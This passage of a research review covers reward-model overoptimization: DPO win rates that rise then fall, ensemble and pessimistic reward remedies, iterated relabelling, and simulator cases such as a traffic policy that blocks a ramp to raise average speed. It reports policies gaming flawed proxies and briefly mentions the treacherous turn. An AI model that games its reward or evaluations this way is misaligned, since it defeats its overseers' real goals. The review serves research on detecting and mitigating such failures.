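Almost any reward function can take this form, up to a constant for each prompt, so in theory DPO loses nothing by dropping the separate model. Throughout training, the policy is also exactly optimal for its own implicit reward under the KL penalty. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) uses this fact to treat the implicit reward as the proxy. Unusually for a proxy, it changes whenever the policy does.

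### Win rates rise and fall again

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two related methods, SLiC and IPO. Each method applies a different loss to z, the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one.

| Method | Loss | Effect of increasing z |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(z) | always lowers the loss, but by less and less |
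| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | lowers the loss up to z = 1, then has no effect |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | lowers the loss up to z = 1, then raises it |

The team trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries from the 2020 project. They used seven values of β and made one pass through the data. GPT-4 then compared each policy's summaries with those in the dataset on 256 held-out posts. At this sample size, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so individual results are noisy.

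With all three losses, win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence increased. The fall often began well before the end of the single pass through the data. Under weak regularization, most of the runs with 6.9 billion parameters peaked within the first quarter of the data, or about 23,000 comparisons. The timing of each peak is approximate because the paper plots the win rates without listing them and the team evaluated only a few checkpoints per run. Training used each comparison only once, so repetition cannot explain the decline. The team found similar curves with a Gemma 2 model trained on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons.

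IPO was the least prone to overoptimization. At a given β, its policies stayed closer to the reference policy, and the largest showed little or no decline. A plausible reason is that IPO's loss penalizes the policy when the preferred response's lead over the rejected one exceeds a target. SLiC, whose loss only stops rewarding a larger lead, behaved much like DPO.

The smallest policies moved farthest at a given β and began to decline almost immediately, while the largest were more resistant. In DPO, the policy and the reward model are the same network, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of a larger policy from that of a larger reward model. Gao and colleagues had already found that larger reward models are harder to overoptimize, so the result does not necessarily contradict the claim that stronger optimizers do worse.

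The 2022 equation for reinforcement learning also fit these curves when win rate replaced gold reward. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence. A quadratic in d, the square root of the KL divergence, fit about as well as the reinforcement learning equation. The 2022 equation for best-of-n has this quadratic form. The results therefore support a smooth rise and fall in win rate but don't favor either equation. Both must fail far beyond the peak, where they predict win rates below zero.

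Excess length explains only part of the problem. When the team added a length penalty to DPO for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate still peaked and fell, and the decline may have been worse than without the penalty. Among policies of the same size, neither the training loss nor the implicit reward's accuracy at predicting preferences had a clear relationship with the win rate, so these measures were of little use for detecting the decline.

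### Answers that nobody compared

A common explanation for the decline in RLHF is that the reward model overrates some of the new answers the policy produces. DPO never scores new answers during training, so Rafailov and colleagues suggest instead that the decline occurs because the training comparisons don't determine the probabilities of answers they don't include.

Their simplest example has one prompt and three possible answers. Labellers compare the first two answers twice and disagree. If the initial policy gives each answer a probability of one third, the DPO loss is lowest whenever the first two are equally probable. The loss is therefore the same whether the policy gives them 50% each or gives them 1% each and the remaining 98% to the third answer, which nobody has judged.

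A similar thing can happen when labellers agree. Suppose there are three possible answers, labellers prefer the first to the second, and training moves the probabilities from a third each to 10%, 0.1% and 89.9%. The loss improves because the first answer is now 100 times as probable as the second, even though the first has become less likely. Several groups have seen DPO lower the probability of both answers in a pair. Rafailov and colleagues found that this isn't always harmful, since win rates first rose and only later fell as preferred answers lost probability.

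Real datasets leave far more room for this than the example does. The 92,000 comparisons involve at most 184,000 summaries, while a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows more than 10^225 texts of 48 tokens. The argument shows only that the loss permits bad solutions. Training might still avoid them because neural networks tend to treat similar answers alike. To test this, the team trained a small network on three demonstrations and a single comparison between sequences of actions. DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences absent from the data, although repeated DPO runs differed a good deal.

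*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) supports the diagnosis by proving that the DPO loss has exactly one optimum if every answer has some chance of appearing in a comparison and the loss averages over all such comparisons. In the example with three answers, comparisons that included the third answer would determine its probability.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, explain why the KL penalty does not prevent the drift. In their theory, the amount of data needed to learn a good policy depends on the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) over a policy's own answers. Raising one answer's probability from one in a million to 1% adds 100 to that average but only about 0.08 nats to the KL divergence. A policy can therefore move far beyond what the data support while the KL penalty barely grows. They distinguish this from ordinary overfitting because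 the data contain no information about some alternatives. But they blame the training method more than the data, since a method that treats poorly supported answers pessimistically can provably avoid producing a policy much worse than the initial one.

Missing comparisons may not fully explain the overoptimization. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* cites 2024 experiments by Tang and colleagues in which methods that sampled new answers during training also overoptimized, though less severely than methods trained on a fixed dataset. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed dataset convincingly explained the difference.

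### A decline without a search

In these results, true value also starts to fall under methods with no separate proxy, and *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, treats them as an extension of the 2022 finding. They fit Yudkowsky's account of Goodhart's Curse less well, because a policy in DPO training generates no answers and receives no scores, so it can't search for overrated answers. Probability can shift towards unjudged answers because the loss doesn't prevent this. The closest match is extremal Goodhart, since these answers lie outside the range of the data.

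Turner objects to designs that search for whatever a grader rates highly. DPO involves no such search, yet its policies still get worse, so avoiding those designs is not enough to prevent a decline.

The claim that the gap widens is harder to test here because the implicit reward changes during training, so there is no single proxy to plot against true quality. Rafailov and colleagues acknowledge that reward hacking is not well defined for these methods.

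### A possible threshold

In *The Viscosity of Logic*, Pollanen (2026) used DPO to train three 7-billion-parameter models at 13 values of β between 0.0005 and 0.1. Three short logic problems tested whether each model assigned more probability to correct answers than to wrong ones. Pollanen reported that Mistral's average logic score changed abruptly with β and was positive only at 0.008, 0.010 and 0.012. LLaMA-2's score stayed negative, and Qwen-1.5's changed smoothly.

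The evidence for a threshold in Mistral is weak. Its score moved between −0.06 and 0.16 as β went from 0.008 to 0.012, and was below zero at 0.009. Five runs at β = 0.006 that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of about 0.13, so much of this variation could be noise. The scores better support a broad rise from about −0.4 at both ends to roughly zero in the middle than a range with sharp edges. The results are also hard to compare with the KL curves, because Pollanen treats a larger β as stronger optimization, whereas in the derivation of DPO a larger β keeps the optimum closer to the initial policy.

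The LLaMA-2 results are a more direct example of a proxy diverging from a goal. Across the 13 settings, models with a larger lead in implicit reward tended to have lower logic scores, with a correlation of −0.91. Selecting the model with the largest lead would therefore have favored poor reasoning, at least on these three problems.

Pollanen also reports that damage from a high β persists after β is lowered. Mistral models trained for 200 steps at β = 0.02 and then 200 at 0.01 averaged −0.12 on logic, compared with 0.29 for models trained only for 200 steps at 0.01. But the first group trained for twice as long, and Rafailov and colleagues found that longer training alone can make DPO policies worse.

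### Reweighting the comparisons

The importance-sampling paper introduced IS-DPO, a variant of DPO, to correct a weakness in DPO's built-in regularization. For small changes to the policy, the DPO loss contains a term that acts like a KL penalty, but only if the compared answers come from the current policy. In practice they come from the initial policy. As the current policy moves away from the initial one, the term stops approximating the KL penalty and can lower the probability of both answers in a pair.

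IS-DPO multiplies each pair's loss by

w = ( π(a|x) / π₀(a|x) ) · ( π(b|x) / π₀(b|x) )

Importance sampling is a standard statistical method for estimating an average under one distribution from samples of another. Here it makes the old comparisons stand in for comparisons between the current policy's answers. If both answers have become twice as probable, the pair counts four times as much. If both have fallen to a tenth of their initial probability, it counts a hundredth as much. A cap on w stops a few pairs from dominating the training. (The paper's formula prints "max" where a cap requires "min".)

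The team trained Llama models with 3 billion parameters on Reddit summaries, using a gold model with 8 billion parameters for the labels and final judgments. They made two passes through the data at β = 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. At the weakest setting, β = 0.01, DPO and most of the other methods they tested peaked after 30–40% of the data and then declined. The team reports that IS-DPO kept improving or levelled off. At β = 0.1, IS-DPO moved farther from the initial policy than the other methods did and achieved a higher win rate. The benefit was smaller on Anthropic's dialogues, where GPT-4 preferred IS-DPO's answers to the dataset's preferred ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO.

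IS-DPO's policies stopped near d = 5.5, or about 30 nats. The average ratio of new to initial probability fell during training, so each update had less and less effect, which the researchers compare to early stopping. They did not test what would happen if the policy kept moving, so the absence of a downturn does not show that IS-DPO makes large movements safe. Reweighting the preference pairs cannot supply this evidence, because each pair records a judgment of only its own two answers.

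## Ensembles, cautious rewards and fresh labels

If a reward model is unreliable on unfamiliar answers, one remedy is to estimate where it is unreliable and trust its scores less there. Yudkowsky objects that a wide enough search will also find errors in the reliability estimate. This objection can be tested. If he is right, true quality should still decline under any such remedy, only later, and the bad answers that get through should be those whose reliability estimates are also wrong.

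### Three ways to combine scores

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained for the same task from different random starting points. Its members mostly agree on answers like those in the training data and disagree more on unusual ones, so disagreement can act as a warning. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* compares three rules for turning the members' scores into one reward. The mean rule takes the average, the worst-case rule takes the lowest score, and the variance penalty subtracts λ times the variance of the scores from the average, where λ sets the strength of the penalty.

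The invented scores below show how the rules treat four answers to one prompt, with five members and λ = 0.5.

| Answer | True value | Members' scores | Mean | Worst case | Variance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored correctly | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Overrated by one member | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 6 | 1.2 | 0 | −1.7 |
| Overrated by every member | 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
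| Underrated by one member | 3 | 3, 3, 3, 3, 0 | 2.4 | 0 | 1.7 |

If one member overrates a worthless answer badly enough, the mean rule ranks it above the correctly scored one, while the other two rules do not. No rule helps when every member makes the same mistake. The worst-case rule is also too cautious about the best answer in the table, giving it the same score as a worthless one.

The worst-case rule also needs scores on a common scale. Because the zero point of each reward model is arbitrary, one member might score every answer to a prompt three points below the others. The lowest score would then always come from that member, and the ensemble would behave like a single model. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues prevented this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) by adding a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

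### Five copies of one pretrained model

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, by a team from Cambridge and University College London, followed the gold-model design of 2022. A 1.4-billion-parameter policy answered 46,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeled the better answer in each pair. The team ran the experiments both with exact labels and with 25% label noise. Each ensemble had five proxies, usually with 44 million parameters each. The five started from the same pretrained model, learned from the same comparisons, and differed only in data order and the initial values of the layer that outputs the score.

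For best-of-n sampling, the team drew up to 12,500 samples per prompt (8.4 nats), which took about 700 GPU-hours. Gold reward did not start to fall under the worst-case rule or the variance penalty, with or without label noise, but it did under the mean rule when labels were noisy. At the largest n, ensembles scored about 30% higher than a single reward model when labels were exact and about 75% higher when they were noisy. The noisy case is the more informative test because gold reward declined little without noise.

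Overoptimization was harder to prevent with PPO. The two cautious rules reduced it but eliminated it only after the team added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which considerably lowered the final gold reward. If a KL penalty works like early stopping, as Gao and colleagues found, the ensemble had moved the point where gold reward starts to fall past the point where a lightly penalized run stops.

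During PPO training on noisy labels, the variance of the members' scores grew about 2.5 times under the mean rule, so the policy was moving towards answers on which the members disagreed. Under the variance penalty it grew by only about 20%. The penalty therefore changed the policy's behaviour, but the lower variance is only weak evidence about the quality of the answers, because a policy can keep disagreement low by finding either good answers or answers that all five members overrate.

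### Which ensembles differ enough

Eisenstein and colleagues at Google suspected that ensemble members built on the same pretrained model would share too many mistakes. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They then fine-tuned each model into a reward model five times, giving 25 reward models for each size and task. From these they built two kinds of five-member ensemble. The members of a pretrain ensemble came from five different pretrained models, while the members of a finetune ensemble all came from one.

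The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary data. On Reddit summaries, the accuracy of the largest ones averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two of them each chose the best of 64 summaries, they agreed only 43% of the time if they shared a pretrained model, and 26% if they did not.

This also matters for the split-data test that Bai and colleagues used. The largest models gave the best-of-64 summaries they had selected an average score of 2.88. Other models from the same pretraining gave those summaries 2.63, and models from a different pretraining gave them 2.35. A test reward model that shares its pretraining with the training reward model therefore detects less than half of the overrating that an independently pretrained one detects.

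Pretrain ensembles also did better in optimization. With the largest reward models and n = 64, the summary selected by a pretrain ensemble scored higher than one from the initial policy 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a finetune ensemble and 85.3% for a single model. These scores came from a bigger reward model trained on the same comparisons. The scoring rule mattered less than the choice of members, and the mean was usually the best rule or close to it.

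In reinforcement learning, the turning point moved but did not disappear for the smallest reward models. The table shows the bigger reward model's scores for chat answers. Each row is a set of separate training runs, and a lower KL penalty allows more optimization. Both ensembles use the mean rule.

| KL penalty weight | Single model | Finetune ensemble | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
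| 0.1 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.50 | 1.75 |
| 0.025 | −0.35 | 0.04 | 1.22 |

The score peaks at a penalty weight of 0.1 with a single model and 0.05 with a pretrain ensemble, then falls as the penalty weakens. With pretrain ensembles of larger reward models, the score did not fall even at the weakest penalties tested. However, the judge that gave these scores had learned from the same comparisons as the ensembles. PaLM 2, a different language model that had not seen the comparisons, found more cases in which further optimization made the answers worse.

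### Errors that every member shares

Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that training had strengthened, and found five that a pretrain ensemble did not prevent:

- Chat answers turned into lists. About 8% of answers in the preference data had this format, and it was no more common among preferred answers than rejected ones. After training against the ensemble, about half did.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
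- The longest passage that a summary shared with the post also doubled.
- Summaries of news articles trained for factual accuracy became shorter.
- Those news summaries also left out more of the numbers.

Every reward model for that task favoured leaving out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid factual errors, and ensembles brought little improvement. The team's explanation is that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers close to the boundary between good and bad, but poorly for answers far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same way. Optimization pushes the policy towards those distant answers.

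This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's prediction, because the surviving errors are the ones that the safeguard missed. It is less clear how much harm they did, because nobody asked people to rate the altered answers, and a longer summary can be a better one. The measurements do show that the policy went far beyond anything in the preference data and that no member of the ensemble penalized it for doing so.

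Pretraining five models takes a lot of compute, so later work has looked for ensembles that need less. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists several, including one shared network with several output layers, small sets of added weights for each member, and a single model whose parameters are the average of several others. Versions that start from a single pretrained network have the weakness the Google experiments identified.

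### Lowering scores that the data do not support

Another approach builds the caution into a single reward model. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, start with an ordinary reward model and then train it further to minimize

(average score of best-of-n answers − average score of reference answers) + c · loss

In each step, the current reward model picks the best of 64 sampled answers, and training lowers that answer's score relative to a reference answer from a policy that imitates the dataset. Training also includes the usual pairwise logistic loss, weighted by c, which penalizes lowering a score where that would contradict the labellers. Answers that resemble the winners of many comparisons therefore keep their high scores, while answers unlike anything in the data lose theirs because no comparisons counteract the reduction.

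The paper proves that best-of-n sampling with the resulting reward model does almost as well as with any other reward model, provided that the comparisons cover the answers the other model would select. The possible shortfall shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. The proof also assumes that the network can represent the true reward exactly, which rules out some of the errors at issue.

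The bound is too loose to be useful. It contains the factor (1 + e^R)², where scores lie between −R and R. For R = 5 and 100,000 comparisons, it allows a shortfall of more than 17 points, although no two policies can differ by more than 10. The theorem also covers only best-of-n, so only experiments support using the method with reinforcement learning.

Those experiments used Reddit summaries and models with 1 billion parameters, and a language model compared their output with human-written summaries. The initial policy won 25.6% of these comparisons.

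| Reward model in PPO | KL penalty | Win rate | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | no | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | no | 40.8% | 114.0 |

The pessimistic reward model kept a policy trained without a KL penalty from collapsing, and a policy at 114 nats was still much better than the one it started from. This is strong evidence that a large KL divergence is not harmful in itself. But the advantage over an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty is only 0.6 percentage points. The table also reports only the end of each run, so we can't tell whether the win rate had already peaked, or what would have happened at 193 nats.

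### A limit on rare answers

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, leave the reward model as it is and change how a system selects answers. They assume that the reward model's squared error, averaged over the initial policy's answers, is a known small number ε². They then ask how close any selection method can come to a better policy π*. The answer depends on coverage, for which they use the average ratio from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*,

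C = E[ π*(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ]

where the average is over answers from π*. If π* always gives one excellent answer and the initial policy gives it 1% of the time, C is 100. For any selection method, there are cases in which it falls short of π* by at least ¼·√(C·ε²). With C = 100 and a typical error of 0.1, that is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. A small average error can therefore do a lot of damage when good answers are rare, however clever the method.

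Best-of-n can come close to this limit if n is well chosen and no answer is much more likely under π* than under the initial policy. The paper proves that best-of-n gets worse once n is too large. A rare overrated answer is enough to cause this, as in Garrabrant's example. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is worthless but gets the top score of 1. The average squared error is only 0.0001, yet at n = 10,000 best-of-n selects such an answer 63% of the time.

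Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, penalizes the average of π(y|x)/π₀(y|x) instead of its logarithm. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* had proposed this kind of penalty for training. If a policy maximizes its average score minus β/2 times that average ratio, the best policy multiplies each answer's initial probability by a number that grows linearly with the score. Under a KL penalty, the number would grow exponentially. For scores between 0 and 1, the multiplier is at most 1 + 1/β. At β = 0.05 this limit is 21, so the overrated answers in the example can reach a probability of at most 0.21%. With a KL penalty of the same weight, the limit on the multiplier is e^20, or about 485 million.

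The method draws n answers and accepts or rejects them at random so that the result approximates this policy. Once n is large enough, more draws only improve the approximation, so performance does not decline as n grows. Huang and colleagues also prove that with a suitable β the method matches the best achievable performance up to constant factors, and it needs only the average measure of coverage. It does not require knowing which scores are wrong, so it avoids Yudkowsky's objection about estimates of reliability. It still needs a good choice of β, and if good answers are very rare, the cap limits them as much as bad ones.

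In a test on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy under best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew. InferenceTimePessimism avoided this decline by ending the optimization, so the proxy reward stopped rising past a certain n.

### Asking people again

Developers can also use iterated RLHF, in which they collect labellers' comparisons of the current policy's answers, fit a new reward model and optimize again. This way, the reward model is trained on the kind of answer it scores.

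Gao and colleagues used their reinforcement learning equation to estimate the benefit. They made two assumptions. The coefficients a and b stay the same in every round, and distances d add up, so that two rounds of 4 nats each (d = 2) take the policy to 16 nats (d = 4). If k rounds each cover a distance of d/k, each contributes (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d(a − b·log d) + b·d·log k

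The last term is the gain from relabelling, which offsets part of the loss from b.

With a = 1 and b = 0.4, the values used earlier, one round peaks at 20 nats with a gain of 1.8. Covering the same distance in four rounds would raise the gain to 4.3. Continuing to the new peak would give four times the original peak gain, at 16 times the KL divergence. Gao and colleagues noted that the estimate can hold only up to some number of rounds, because the equation fails at very short distances. In this example, the estimated gain exceeds the theoretical ceiling of 1.41·d once the same distance is split into 13 rounds.

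Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured overoptimisation across four rounds of RLHF, with a gold model as the labeller. The policy had 410 million parameters and most proxy reward models had 70 million. In each round, they added comparisons for 1,000 instructions, then ran 6,000 steps of PPO with almost no KL penalty. They repeated most settings with eight random seeds.

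In the first round, gold reward fell below its starting level beyond about 200 nats. When each round restarted from the initial policy, gold reward in the fourth round stayed positive even at large distances. Fitting the reward model to the comparisons from all rounds together gave the best results. Part of that advantage comes from having four times as much data, but fresh comparisons help even when their number stays the same, since a reward model fitted only to the latest 1,000 also did much better than the first one.

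Gains became small after about three rounds, and some overoptimization remained in every setting. The estimate also predicts shrinking gains at a fixed distance, since log k grows slowly. In the estimate, the second round provides half of the benefit of four rounds, and the fourth provides a fifth. But the researchers did not fit a and b, and the estimate assumes that each round continues from the previous round's policy, unlike their best method.

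When they did continue from the previous policy, it did not recover from early overoptimization, and average gold reward was no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. They attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. The estimate is consistent with this result because it assumes short rounds. If every round runs far past its turning point, the same equation adds up losses. Starting each round partway between the previous round's starting and final parameters worked better, but the worst runs still did not recover.

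Relabelling may also leave some errors in place. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that policies and evaluators that repeatedly adapt to each other often end up with the same blind spots. The four-round experiment could not detect such errors, because the gold model that supplied the labels also scored the results.

### How far the tests reach

| Remedy | Effect on the turning point | Range tested |
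|---|---|---|
| Cautious ensemble, best-of-n | none seen | 8.4 nats |
| Cautious ensemble, PPO without a KL penalty | smaller decline | about 150 nats |
| Cautious ensemble, PPO with a small KL penalty | none seen | 3,000 training steps |
| Pretrain ensemble, smallest reward models | moves to a weaker KL penalty | penalty weight of 0.025 |
| Pessimistic reward model, PPO | unknown, no collapse | one run, at 114 nats |
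| InferenceTimePessimism | removed, with a proof | 8,192 draws, or 8.0 nats |
| Four rounds of relabelling | smaller decline, gold reward stays positive | beyond 200 nats |

The two best-of-n tests stop short of the 10 nats that Gao and colleagues reached with a single proxy in 2022, so "none seen" covers a narrow range. The PPO figures are hard to compare with one another. For example, the Cambridge and London team estimated KL divergence with a formula that is accurate only when the two policies are close, and cut its plots off at 150 nats.

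Only InferenceTimePessimism has a guarantee against decline at any n, which it achieves by limiting how much more likely any answer can become. Among the remedies that let a policy keep changing, some still showed a decline, though a later or smaller one, and others were not tested far enough to rule one out. A model judged quality in every case except GSM8K, where the problems have known answers.

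## Sudden drops in simulators and games

Language models have mostly got worse gradually under optimization. The main evidence for sudden failure comes from much smaller neural networks that control simulated traffic, lockdowns and insulin doses. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained such networks on hand-written reward functions. Each task had a true reward, representing what a designer wants, and one or more flawed proxies. A program computes all of these exactly, so the experiment needs neither labellers nor a gold model.

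### Four environments and nine proxies

| Environment | What the policy controls | True reward | Flawed proxies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Some of the cars on a highway; simulated human drivers control the rest | Short commutes, little acceleration | Too little weight on acceleration; too little weight on lane changes; average speed instead of commute time; speed near the merge only |
| Pandemic | The level of lockdown | A balance of health, economic and political costs | Too little weight on health; no political cost |
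| Glucose | Insulin doses for a patient with type 1 diabetes | Low cost of treatment | Health risk instead of cost |
| Riverraid, an Atari game | A plane | Points scored with smooth movement | Too little weight on smoothness; an added penalty for shooting |

Pan and colleagues varied the strength of optimization in four ways, mainly by changing the number of parameters in the policy network. They also changed the length of training in Riverraid and how precisely a policy could set a car's acceleration. In the pandemic simulator, they changed the share of the population tested for infection, which affects how much the policy can learn about an outbreak.

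True reward fell in five of the nine cases as policies became more capable. Four of these had a phase transition, a threshold at which behaviour changes in kind and true reward drops sharply. Three of the four were in the traffic simulator, so they are not fully independent. In the fifth case, the glucose task, true reward declined without a sudden drop.

True reward did not fall in the other four cases. One was a "pacifist" version of Riverraid, in which the proxy penalized shooting. A wrong proxy can be harmless if the strategies that raise it also raise true reward, or at least don't lower it.

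### The car that stops merging

The best-known phase transition comes from the traffic proxy that uses average speed instead of commute time. Cars merging from a ramp onto a busy highway slow the cars already there. A smaller network controlling the car on the ramp merges it, while a larger one stops it and never merges. The highway traffic then flows freely, and because highway cars outnumber those on the ramp, average speed rises. Average commute time gets worse because the cars on the ramp never arrive.

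An invented example shows how average speed and average travel time can both rise. Suppose 18 cars are on the highway and 2 are on the ramp, and each has 2 kilometres to travel. If the ramp cars merge, all 20 travel at 20 metres per second and arrive after 100 seconds. If the ramp is blocked, the highway cars travel at 25 metres per second and arrive after 80 seconds, while the other two stand still. Average speed rises from 20 to 22.5 metres per second. After ten minutes, average travel time is 132 seconds, and it keeps growing for as long as the ramp stays blocked.

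In the pandemic simulator, the drop occurred when the proxy ignored political cost. A larger policy imposed restrictions much earlier than a smaller one, while few people were in intensive care. This kept infections low and avoided stricter measures later, so it scored well on health and the economy. But the public could see little reason for strict rules so early, and the true reward penalized that political cost.

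### Was there a warning in the correlation?

Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated before optimization in most cases, often strongly, so a high correlation did not guarantee that a proxy was safe. In the traffic case with average speed, however, the correlation was negative, and a designer who measured it could have foreseen the problem.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, found that faster traffic correlated with shorter commutes in the same simulator under a base policy that imitated a standard model of human driving. The two results can both be right, because a correlation depends on the behaviour that supplies the data. Among policies that sometimes block the ramp, the fastest highway may have the worst commutes. Checking the correlation on ordinary driving would therefore not reveal the blocked ramp.

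Laidlaw and colleagues build a definition of reward hacking on this observation. A reward function counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation r with the true reward under the base policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy does. They also prove a limit on the damage:

true gain ≥ (1/r) · ( proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

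Both gains are relative to the base policy, in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. The chi-squared divergence, χ², measures how far the optimized policy has moved from the base policy. It equals Huang and colleagues' coverage ratio minus one, applied to the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions.

For example, suppose r is 0.8 and the proxy gain is 2. If χ² is 9, the true gain is at least 0.25. If χ² is 16, the bound falls to −0.5 and no longer rules out a loss. The bound weakens smoothly with distance, so it allows a sudden collapse but does not predict one.

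### How solid are the jumps?

The change in the car's behaviour is stronger evidence than the shape of the plotted curve. The text of the 2022 paper does not give the number of random seeds per network size, and a noisy transition can look clean when there are few runs. The paper's separate test of methods for detecting abnormal policies uses only 10 to 23 labelled policies per task, so few of them can lie close to any one threshold.

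Network size also spans a wide range, and plotting it on a logarithmic axis can make a decline look steeper. On an axis from 100 to 1 million parameters, a steady decline between 10,000 and 30,000 would take up only about an eighth of the width, so it would look like a cliff even though the network had tripled in size. But whatever the axis, a car that stops for good is behaving in a fundamentally different way from one that merges.

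Laidlaw and colleagues provide a partial check with five seeds per setting. Without a penalty for moving away from the base policy, true reward in the traffic simulator fell to −57.4 thousand, compared with −2.3 thousand for the base policy. They then added penalties of different strengths. The table shows median true reward, in thousands, when the penalty was the KL divergence between the actions of the trained and base policies.

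| Traffic: penalty weight | Traffic: true reward | Glucose: penalty weight | Glucose: true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00005 | −50.0 | 0.0006 | −590 |
| 0.0001 | −45.7 | 0.0015 | −460 |
| 0.00025 | −1.3 | 0.003 | −270 |
| 0.0005 | −1.5 | 0.006 | −155 |
| 0.001 | −1.7 | 0.015 | −84 |

In the traffic task, multiplying the penalty by 2.5 raised a disastrous result above the base policy's. In the glucose task, recovery was gradual and took a 25-fold increase. The 2022 paper found the same contrast, even though Laidlaw and colleagues swapped the glucose rewards, making patient health the true reward and the cost of insulin the proxy. The type of penalty also matters. With a chi-squared penalty on actions, the glucose result jumped too, from −581 to −94, when the penalty weight doubled.

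Another traffic setting shows why the number of seeds matters. With a chi-squared penalty on situations and actions together, the median at one weight was −1.35, but the standard deviation was 30. That spread would fit two of the five runs failing completely while the other three did well. Near such a threshold, a single run per setting could either succeed or fail, and an average over runs would suggest a moderate loss that occurred in no run.

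Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, also reused the traffic, pandemic and glucose tasks, with three seeds. Policies trained on average speed blocked the ramp again. Their method adds a learned correction to the hand-written proxy, fitted to comparisons between the current policy's behaviour and a reference policy's. With some competing methods, performance fluctuated as more comparisons came in, which they attribute to the fact that small changes in a reward function can cause large changes in a policy's performance. With longer training on their repaired rewards, performance remained good in the traffic and pandemic tasks but eventually fell in the glucose task.

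These later experiments confirm that the blocked ramp is a repeatable failure. They do not test the threshold in network size, because neither team varied the size of the policy network.

### Few strategies to choose from

A jump may be easier to produce in a small simulator because a policy has few ways to behave. At each step, the pandemic policy can only raise, lower or maintain the level of restrictions. In traffic, one car in the right place can block everyone behind it, and a ramp is either open or blocked. An insulin dose, however, can vary by any amount, so the glucose policy can become harmful gradually.

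The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty shows how a single strategy can take over. Suppose a policy initially uses a harmful strategy once in a million attempts, and that this strategy earns Δ more proxy reward than the usual one. Under a penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies the odds of the harmful strategy by e^(Δ/β). When Δ/β is 10, the strategy appears in about 2% of attempts. When β halves and Δ/β reaches 20, it appears in 99.8%. The frequency changes smoothly with β, but a developer who tries only these two settings sees a jump.

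If the policy instead starts out using a strategy in half of its attempts, that share rises to 73% when Δ/β reaches 1 and 88% when it reaches 2. Harm from many common strategies, each slightly overrated, therefore builds up more gradually than harm from one rare, highly rewarded strategy.

This explanation does not cover changes in network size, where a small network may be unable to carry out the harmful strategy at all. Bostrom's treacherous turn and Arbital's context disaster both involve this kind of change, in which a new capability makes a destructive strategy possible. The traffic car is a simple working example of the mechanism, without any deception. It is weak evidence of how often a more complex system would reach such a threshold, because the designers chose proxies that they expected to go wrong.

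### Atari agents and a frozen reward model

Collapse can also happen with a learned proxy. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play nine Atari games without access to the score. An annotator compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, and the team used the Bradley–Terry model to fit a reward model to the choices. In most runs the annotator was a program that preferred the clip with more points, so the game score can serve as the true reward. A full run used 6,800 comparisons over 50 million steps of play, so the annotator judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

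The reward model normally kept learning from new clips while the agent trained. To test its quality, the team froze the reward model from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent against it from scratch. Although the new agents had a fully trained reward model from the start, they did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside a changing one.

In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse. The frozen model's predicted reward rose sharply as the agents found loopholes in it, while the actual score plummeted. Each game's curves come from only one seed, so they are better evidence that a collapse can happen than of how quickly it usually does.

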